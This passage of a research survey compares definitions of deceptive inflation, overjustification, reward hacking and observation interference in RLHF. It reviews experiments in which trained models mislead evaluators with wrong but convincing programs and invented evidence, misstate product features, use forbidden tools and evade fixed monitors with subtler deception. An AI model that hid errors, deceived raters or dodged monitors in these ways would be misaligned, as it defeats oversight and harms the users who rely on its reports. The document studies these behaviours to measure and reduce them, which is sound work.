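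Hackability is a property of two reward functions, so it does not show which policy training will produce. With p_H = 0.9, RLHF selects normal logging, which is the best policy, but J and J_obs are still hackable because they rank two other policies in opposite orders. Under J_obs, trying CUDA without the drivers and showing the error scores −5, while doing nothing scores −5.4. Under J, doing nothing scores 5 points higher.

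*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking more narrowly. A proxy is reasonable if its rewards correlate positively with the true rewards over the states and actions that a base policy visits. In RLHF, the base policy is the model before RLHF training. This definition excludes proxies such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a reasonable proxy has a lower true value than the base policy.

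With normal logging as the base policy, the state rewards that reproduce the rater's choices in the CUDA example have a correlation of 0.96 with the true ones, so the proxy is reasonable. Hiding errors is then reward hacking because it lowers J from 3.5 to 3. If the base policy is to stop after installing the drivers, hiding errors raises J from 1 to 3 and is not reward hacking. A real base model might mix the two. If it tries CUDA with normal logging 90% of the time and otherwise stops, its J is 3.25 and hiding errors is still reward hacking. If it tries CUDA only 60% of the time, its J is 2.5 and hiding errors is not reward hacking.

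Laidlaw and colleagues also use the base policy to prevent reward hacking. Let ρ be the correlation, let J̃ be the value of a policy by the proxy, and let σ and σ̃ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy. They prove that

(J(π) − J(π_base)) / σ ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (J̃(π) − J̃(π_base)) / σ̃ − √((1 − ρ²) χ²) ].

χ² measures how much the states and actions that π visits differ from those the base policy visits. If the right-hand side is positive, π is better than the base policy under the true reward. Developers can therefore maximise the proxy minus a penalty based on χ². If the base policy never hides an error, χ² is infinite for any policy that does, and the penalty rules that policy out. The penalty would also rule out any policy that takes a useful action the base policy never takes.

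In an RLHF experiment, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one served as the proxy. Training without a penalty lowered the true score from 16.37 to 9.16. Training with the χ² penalty raised it to 16.94 instead, and training with the penalty developers normally use raised it to 16.81.

This method needs no model of what the rater believes, which is a considerable practical advantage. But the definition behind it doesn't distinguish a fooled rater from a badly written score. In one of the simulations by Laidlaw and colleagues, a robot that should water tomatoes stands in a sprinkler from which every plant appears watered. In another, self-driving cars block a motorway's entry ramps, which raises the average speed of traffic but leaves other drivers waiting. Both count as reward hacking, although only the first resembles hiding dirt under the couch. A better view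 of the plants might solve the first problem, while the second needs a better measure of traffic.

### When a good assistant hides information

In an assistance game, a human and an AI share the same reward function, but only the human knows what it is, so the AI has to learn it from what the human does. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which each of them sees only part of the situation. The AI gains nothing by merely looking good, but it may still have reasons to limit what the human sees.

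An action is observation-interfering if some other action would have the same effect on the world and the reward but would give the human more information. One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing the true state, but not the reverse. For example, a normal installation log is more informative than a silenced one, because deleting the error message from the normal log produces the silenced one. The message can't be reliably restored, since a silent log may also mean that the assistant never tried to install CUDA.

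The suffix is therefore interference if r = 0 and a failure is the same state in the model whether or not the log shows it. At r = 1 it is not interference, because a hidden failure earns a lower reward than a reported one. Emmons and colleagues require equal rewards because an assistant sometimes has to choose between informing the human and doing the task well. Overjustification concerns that choice, which their definition does not cover.

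An optimal assistant would not hide the failure. In one of their examples, logging is off by default and an attempt to install CUDA works half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which gains 1 point if CUDA works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Running it without a log would lose half a point on average, so the user doesn't run it. If a log shows whether the installation worked, the user runs the experiment only after a success and gains half a point on average. The assistant shares that gain, so it turns logging on before attempting the installation. More generally, Emmons and colleagues proved that if the assistant knows nothing that the human can't see, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference.

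Interference can be the best choice when the assistant knows something useful and can't tell the user directly. Suppose a user lists the available versions of CUDA and has to pick one. Only one of the four is compatible with the other software on the computer. The assistant knows which, but it can only remove versions from the list. The user picks the right version one time in four from the full list, and every time if the assistant removes the three incompatible versions. (The original example has ten versions and doesn't specify how many are available and compatible.) Each removal is interference, because the full list would tell the user more about what is available, but the best assistant makes all three.

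The definitions disagree more about this case than about the hidden error. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the assistant deceives the user because it intends them to act as if the other three versions were unavailable, and they do. Under the 2024 formula of Abdulhai and colleagues, the assistant is altruistic if the reward is a working installation. It shows neither deceptive inflation nor overjustification relative to an assistant that leaves the list alone. If the user still gives the one remaining version a 25% chance of working, they underestimate the result, so E+ falls while J rises.

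Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, even if the assistant interferes. A user who knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions learns from the short list exactly which version to install, so the removals are informative at the level of the whole policy. Emmons and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference at this level. The hidden error would also be informative to users who knew that the assistant always tries to install CUDA and always adds the suffix, because they would read silence as a failure. The harm arises because raters in RLHF don't know this.

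If the assistant can communicate with the user, it has no reason to edit the list, because it can tell the user which version to install. Emmons and colleagues proved that if the assistant can send the human unlimited messages, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference, even at the level of single actions. They expect interference to remain relevant in practice, because messages take time to read, and people and AI systems sometimes misunderstand each other.

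An assistant that can communicate with the user may still have reasons to interfere. It may alter the options on a user's screen to find out what the user prefers, if their ordinary choices would not reveal it. It may also shorten an explanation because people make mistakes. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational user with β = 1 has to choose between two settings. One is worthless and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 point or 7. A full manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a summary shows only which is better. With the summary, the better setting looks worth 4 points and the user picks it 98% of the time, for an average of 3.93 points. With the manual, they pick it almost every time when it is worth 7 points but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, for an average of 3.86. The summary does better because Boltzmann-rational users make more mistakes when they know that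 little is at stake.

Hiding information is therefore not always a sign of misaligned aims, and a monitor that flagged every suppressed message would also flag some good assistants. It also helps to ask whether the assistant could have reported the information with little downside and whether the user would have done better with it. The answer to both is yes for the hidden installation error, since normal logging would have had no downside and the user could have acted on the message.

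### The verdicts compared

| Definition | What it compares | Baseline | Role of intent | Model of the human | Verdict on the hidden error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues | Estimated and true returns | The best policy | None | A fixed belief about each log | Deceptive inflation |
| Ward and colleagues, restated by Sahbane and colleagues | The rater's belief and the facts | The assistant's choice if approval were guaranteed | Required | An agent whose choices reveal its beliefs | Deception if the assistant learned it from ratings |
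| Chen and colleagues | The rater's belief and the assistant's | None | None, but the assistant must benefit | Acts reasonably on a belief | Deception if the assistant registers the failure |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024 | The user's reward with and without the log | Acting on prior beliefs | None | Updates a belief, then acts on it | Depends on the user's prior belief |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025 | The user's beliefs and the facts | Beliefs before the log | None | A probability for each fact | Misleading if the log lowers suspicion |
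| Skalse and colleagues | Two rankings of policies | Any other policy | None | None | J and J_obs are hackable |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | The true values of two policies | The base policy | None | None | Reward hacking relative to normal logging, but not to stopping |
| Emmons and colleagues | What two actions let the human see | An otherwise identical action | None | A player who shares the assistant's reward | Interference only if r = 0 |

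## Measuring the two errors with people and with AI agents

The installation examples specify the true returns and the rater's beliefs, but researchers who study real raters have to measure both. They mostly use tasks with known answers, such as comprehension questions and school mathematics. People judge the AI's work without seeing the answers, and the researchers compare those judgments with the answer key. Researchers can't learn how often people are wrong from a simulated rater, such as the formula in the CUDA example.

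### From approval to the two errors

Suppose an answer is worth 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a rater who approves an answer expects it to be right. J is then the share of answers that are right, and J_obs is the share the rater approves. Every wrong answer the rater approves adds one point of overestimation, so E+ is the share of all answers that are wrong but approved. Likewise, E− is the share that are right but rejected. The rater's estimate is on the same scale as the truth, so we don't need to choose a zero point.

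Experimenters usually report the false positive rate instead, which is the share of wrong answers that raters approve:

false positive rate = E+ / (1 − J).

The false positive rate can rise while E+ falls, or the reverse. The table shows three imaginary models that each answer 100 questions.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Wrong answers approved | False positive rate | E+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
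| Reference model | 50 | 50 | 20 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Model A | 80 | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0.12 |
| Model B | 20 | 80 | 24 | 30% | 0.24 |

Model A's mistakes are more convincing than the reference model's, but they are so rare that the rater approves fewer mistakes overall. This makes E+ lower, so model A can't show deceptive inflation relative to the reference model. Model B's mistakes are easier to spot, but there are so many that the rater approves more of them overall. The two measures are certain to move together only if accuracy stays the same.

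A researcher can work out both errors from three other figures. The raters' error rate counts both kinds of mistake, so it equals E+ + E−. By the identity used to prove the theorem, approval minus accuracy equals E+ − E−. Therefore

E+ = (error rate + approval − accuracy) / 2,

E− = (error rate − approval + accuracy) / 2.

### People judging answers and programs

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate. It used two small language models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve competition-style problems.

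Human evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after RLHF. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which option was right, with the text available. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes and could write tests and run the code. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know which model had produced the work.

The models trained on approximations of human approval. One version of the question-answering model used a reward model fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other used a reward model fitted to general comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. For programming, there were too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Wen and colleagues chose this rule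 because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate | Estimated change in E+ | Estimated change in E− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% | +10.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% | +8.4 points | −1.0 point |
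| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% | +14.4 points | +0.1 points |

The last two columns apply the formulas above to Wen and colleagues' results, assuming that accuracy stayed the same, since they found that RLHF barely improved it. For each point that accuracy actually rose, the change in E+ would be half a point lower and the change in E− half a point higher. The false positive rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so multiplying them by the share of wrong answers would not give E+ exactly.

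Approval and estimated E+ both rose in all three cases, so the trained models meet both conditions of deceptive inflation relative to the models before RLHF. The estimates show little sign of overjustification. With the task-specific reward, evaluators even rejected more correct answers than before RLHF.

The evaluators took as much care with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed the evaluators' tests. One of these programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear structure made the error easy to find. On the comprehension questions, the trained model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more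 convincing invented evidence.

The theorem compares the trained policy with a truly optimal one rather than with the model before RLHF. Wen and colleagues came closer to that comparison in an additional experiment that rewarded the models for being right instead of for seeming right. On 160 of the questions, accuracy rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate also increased much less than it had under RLHF. Compared with these models, the ones trained for approval seem less accurate, better liked by evaluators and more convincing when wrong, which again suggests deceptive inflation.

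This comparison might also reveal overjustification. The question-answering model trained for accuracy often explained its answers badly, so evaluators chose "unsure", which the study counts as a rejection. Each right answer they marked this way adds to E−. The model trained for approval is less accurate, so if its E− is also lower, it shows overjustification as well. Testing this would require measuring E− for both models on the same questions.

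The evaluators were different people from those whose feedback had trained the models, and no person rated the programs during training. The experiment therefore doesn't test the claim that naive RLHF maximises J_obs for a particular rater. It shows that models trained on a rough approximation of human approval then received more approval from other people, though most of the increase was undeserved.

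### Stories that the model never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that the question-answering model had trained on only the beginning of each story. They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the questions, and for 86–88% of examples it answered no. A model that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed on the others would have been right only 56–57% of the time. The reward models could not check answers against the story because they received only the question, the options and the argument.

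When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the general reward, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time. They then switched to a newer model, gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The shortened stories therefore explain why the model learned so little, but they may not explain all of the original result.

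Wen and colleagues told critics that they limited the reward model's information by design, because human evaluators often lack the time or the means to check a long text. That is a reasonable defence of limiting what the reward model sees, but a weaker one for withholding the story from the model being trained, which could then gain approval only by arguing better. The human evaluators still approved more wrong answers after training, and the definition of deceptive inflation doesn't depend on why they did. But the result is poor evidence about what RLHF teaches a model that can find the right answer.

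The corrected experiment doesn't show how E+ changed either, because Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three training setups and did not repeat the human evaluation. E+ could have fallen even if the model became more persuasive. If evaluators approved 47% of the wrong answers before training and 70% afterwards, as they did in the original study, the rise in accuracy from 49% to 72% would lower E+ from 0.24 to 0.20. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, although roughly a third of the problems were cut off in its input and the limit on the length of its programs may have encouraged dense code.

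### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

Some advice is hard to judge until its outcome is known. For example, a shopper who asks for a television with 8K resolution may be pleased to hear that one is in stock, then disappointed when the television arrives and lacks 8K. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), which shows raters a simulated outcome before asking for their feedback.

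In the main task, a chatbot can see the features of three products, but a shopper can't. The shopper asks the chatbot questions and then buys a product or leaves. Buying nothing is worth 0 points, and buying an unsuitable product is worth −1. A suitable product is worth the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the best purchase is worth 1. Under ordinary RLHF, the raters' satisfaction rose during training while the true value of the purchases fell below zero. The trained chatbot sometimes claimed that products met the shopper's requirements when they did not.

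Liang and colleagues used language models as raters during training, then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Each person made a decision and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirements, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers used these returns to measure regret.

| Training | Immediate rating | Rating after the outcome | True value of the decision | Regret rate |
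|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| RLHS | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two ratings use the same scale, so if the later rating stands in for the true return, the lemma applies directly. Compared with the RLHS chatbot, the RLHF chatbot is rated 0.05 points higher at first but 1.06 points lower after people learn the outcome. The rise in E+ and the fall in E− must therefore add up to 1.11 points. Most of this is probably a rise in E+, since people who used the RLHF chatbot lowered their ratings by 1.09 points on average after learning the outcome. Dividing the total more exactly would require the changes in individual ratings, because increases and decreases can cancel out in the averages.

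The gain of 0.05 points is smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is about 0.14 points with about 100 people per chatbot, so the two chatbots may have looked equally good. If so, the RLHF chatbot would not meet the published definition of deceptive inflation, which requires J_obs to rise. The tie between cleaning the flat and hiding the dirt has the same problem, but this case involves real shoppers and a much worse outcome for them.

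A simulated outcome helps even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, because it doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims. The chatbot can influence what a shopper expects by exaggerating, but it can't change what the simulation shows about the product. Liang and colleagues found that exaggeration therefore stopped improving the chatbot's ratings. The method changes what raters see instead of trying to model their beliefs, much like adding the missing commands to the log in the CUDA example.

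The later rating is still an imperfect measure of the truth. People who bought nothing received no new information, so someone the chatbot had wrongly talked out of buying a suitable product would not find out. Hindsight also helps only with consequences that appear in the simulation, which would have to be very long to show a failed installation breaking another program a year later.

### The price of answers that are easy to check

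Overjustification requires a model to give up some true value while making its good work easier to recognise. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a similar trade-off at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded only correct final answers. This produced the most accurate model, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became almost unreadable. Human contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

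The researchers then trained a model to write solutions that were easier to check. A smaller model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The larger model, the prover, earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. The researchers alternated between training the two models, so the verifier learned to detect the prover's latest misleading solutions.

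By the end of training, the contractors could judge the helpful solutions as well as they could judge those from before training. The model was also more accurate than at the start, but less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for this model and 80% for the one trained only for correct answers.

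If the more accurate model is the reference policy, the 20-point loss meets one condition of overjustification, a fall in J. The other condition is a fall in E−. Like Wen and Liang and their colleagues, Kirchner and colleagues do not report E− separately. They measured how often contractors judged solutions correctly, which combines both kinds of error. The estimates from Wen and colleagues' results are still the closest thing to a measurement of E− with human raters.

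Even a measured fall in E− may only mean that there are fewer correct solutions to reject. Suppose contractors reject one in five correct solutions from either model. E− is then 0.16 at 80% accuracy and 0.12 at 60%, although correct solutions are no easier to recognise. The false negative rate, E− / J, stays at 20%. If it fell to 5%, correct solutions would have become easier to recognise. The definition of overjustification can't distinguish an assistant that shows its solutions are correct from one that produces fewer correct solutions, but reporting this rate would help to do so.

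The legibility tax also has a different cause from the overjustification in the NumPy example. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately rewarded solutions for being easy to check, and used the true answers to do it. In a setup closer to naive RLHF, they trained provers only to convince the verifier, and counted this attack as successful once the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable until the fourth round of training. Provers trained this way learned to pass off wrong answers as right, which looks more like deceptive inflation than overjustification.

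Kim and Lee showed that much of the tax may be avoidable. They trained one model to solve the problems and a second, the translator, to rewrite each solution, without changing its answer, in a form that a verifier could check.

| Training | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Correct answers only | 57.0% |
| One model that solves and convinces | 22.3% |
| Separate solver and translator | 56.9% |

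The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. Kim and Lee caution that separating the two jobs may not explain the whole improvement. Their single model wrote its proof without reasoning privately first, which could also have made it less accurate. Even so, the result resembles collapsing the NumPy installation details under a one-line summary.

The translator also passes on the solver's wrong answers, which are 43% of the total, and a clearer presentation might make people more likely to believe them. When the solver is wrong, Kim and Lee's reward falls as the verifier score rises above average, but below-average scores earn even less, so the reward does not train the translator to make wrong answers look plainly wrong. Kim and Lee did not test the solutions on people, so their experiment shows how to preserve J but not what happens to either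 error.

### Agents with forbidden tools

A person who judges an AI agent often sees the result but not the steps that led to it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, start from Lang and colleagues' theory and measure the resulting mistake with a single number, the evaluation error:

Δ(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

A policy's evaluation error, Δ = E+ − E−, is its average misleadingness. The amount by which a deceptive policy's evaluation error exceeds that of the best policy is called its deceptive advantage. But Δ can also rise because E− falls. In the NumPy example with the doubtful rater, Δ is −2.25 with the default settings and 0 with the verbose option, a rise of 2.25 points, although the assistant has only made its success visible.

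Li and colleagues add a second AI, the monitor, which sees everything the agent did and tries to expose deception. A third AI, the verifier, checks the monitor's accusations, and the agent loses reward for each one the verifier confirms. The agent therefore maximises J_obs minus the expected penalty.

They prove that if the monitor and verifier make no mistakes, and an honest best policy π* exists, a large enough penalty removes the incentive to deceive. Suppose the penalty for every deceptive policy π is greater than Δ(π) − Δ(π*). The agent's payoff from π is then less than

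J_obs(π) − Δ(π) + Δ(π*) = J(π) + Δ(π*).

Since π* has the highest possible J, this is at most J(π*) + Δ(π*), which equals J_obs(π*). The agent would therefore do better by following π*.

The proof rules out deception but not overjustification. Honest policies are not penalized, so the agent still chooses the honest policy that looks best. With the doubtful rater, the verbose option looks better than the default settings and deceives nobody, so an agent trained in this game would still choose it and the user would lose half a point to clutter.

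The experiments used small open-weight models in three settings. In a role-playing task, the agent had a misaligned goal or had made a mistake that only it knew about, and a user asked about it. In SearchQA, a question-answering task, the agent could search for an answer or take it from a forbidden source. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, two restricted tools made the task easier. Li and colleagues first trained agents with ordinary reinforcement learning to succeed at the tasks, then tried different ways of removing the deception. The table gives their results for the largest model, Qwen3-8B.

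| Training | Deceptive replies in role-play | SearchQA: success without the forbidden source | SearchQA: use of the forbidden source | WebShop: success without restricted tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 33.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 30.9% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Penalties from an untrained monitor | 96.6% | 37.6% | 24.8% | 80.5% |
| Penalties from a monitor that keeps learning | 7.2% | 47.4% | 0.0% | 85.9% |

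The monitor has to keep learning because agents find ways around a fixed one. Deception often fell at first and then returned in subtler forms, such as admitting a deliberate act but calling it an accident. A weaker 3-billion-parameter monitor worked about as well as the 8-billion-parameter one, as long as it also kept learning.

The SearchQA result is structured much like the CUDA example. An agent that copies a correct answer from the forbidden source looks successful to a rater who sees only the answer, so the rater may be right about the answer but wrong about how the agent got it. The size of E+ depends on how much the rater minds the broken rule, just as it depends on the concealment penalty r in the CUDA example. Li and colleagues report how often agents broke the rules or deceived the user, but their main results do not include the evaluation error.

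In role-play, more approval did not always come with more deception. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's score under the reward model from −4.31 to 3.16, while the share of deceptive replies fell from 69.0% to 30.9%. This doesn't fit Li and colleagues' statement that such training drove deception to nearly 100% in every task. Their own method reduced deception further, to 7.2%, but its score was lower, at 2.41, so a developer who looked only at the score would have preferred the more deceptive agent.

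Another AI, GPT-5.6 Sol, classified the role-play replies as deceptive or not. Its labels matched those of human judges in 93.3% of 480 cases, which makes these rates fairly credible. But no human raters took part in the training, so the experiment shows what agents learn from automated rewards that don't depend on their methods, not how people would have rated the agents.

### Testing whether a limited view causes omissions

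An agent that writes its own report might not mention an obstacle that blocked its work, such as a missing file. Counting such omissions would not show why the agent made them. It might have learned to write shorter reports for other reasons, or it might not have recognised that the obstacle mattered.

A developer could test whether the raters' limited view causes a model to leave obstacles out of its reports by training two copies of the model on the same tasks. The first copy's raters would see only the final report, while the second copy's raters would also see the obstacles. If the limited view is the cause, the first copy should leave out more obstacles.

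Developers may already have many of the records they need for such a test. OpenAI introduced monitoring of full trajectories, including written reasoning, for the internal development and deployment of GPT-6 Astra and similar models. A researcher could compare these records with the models' reports and count the obstacles the reports omit. Measuring E+ and E− would also require people to read the reports and estimate how well each task went.
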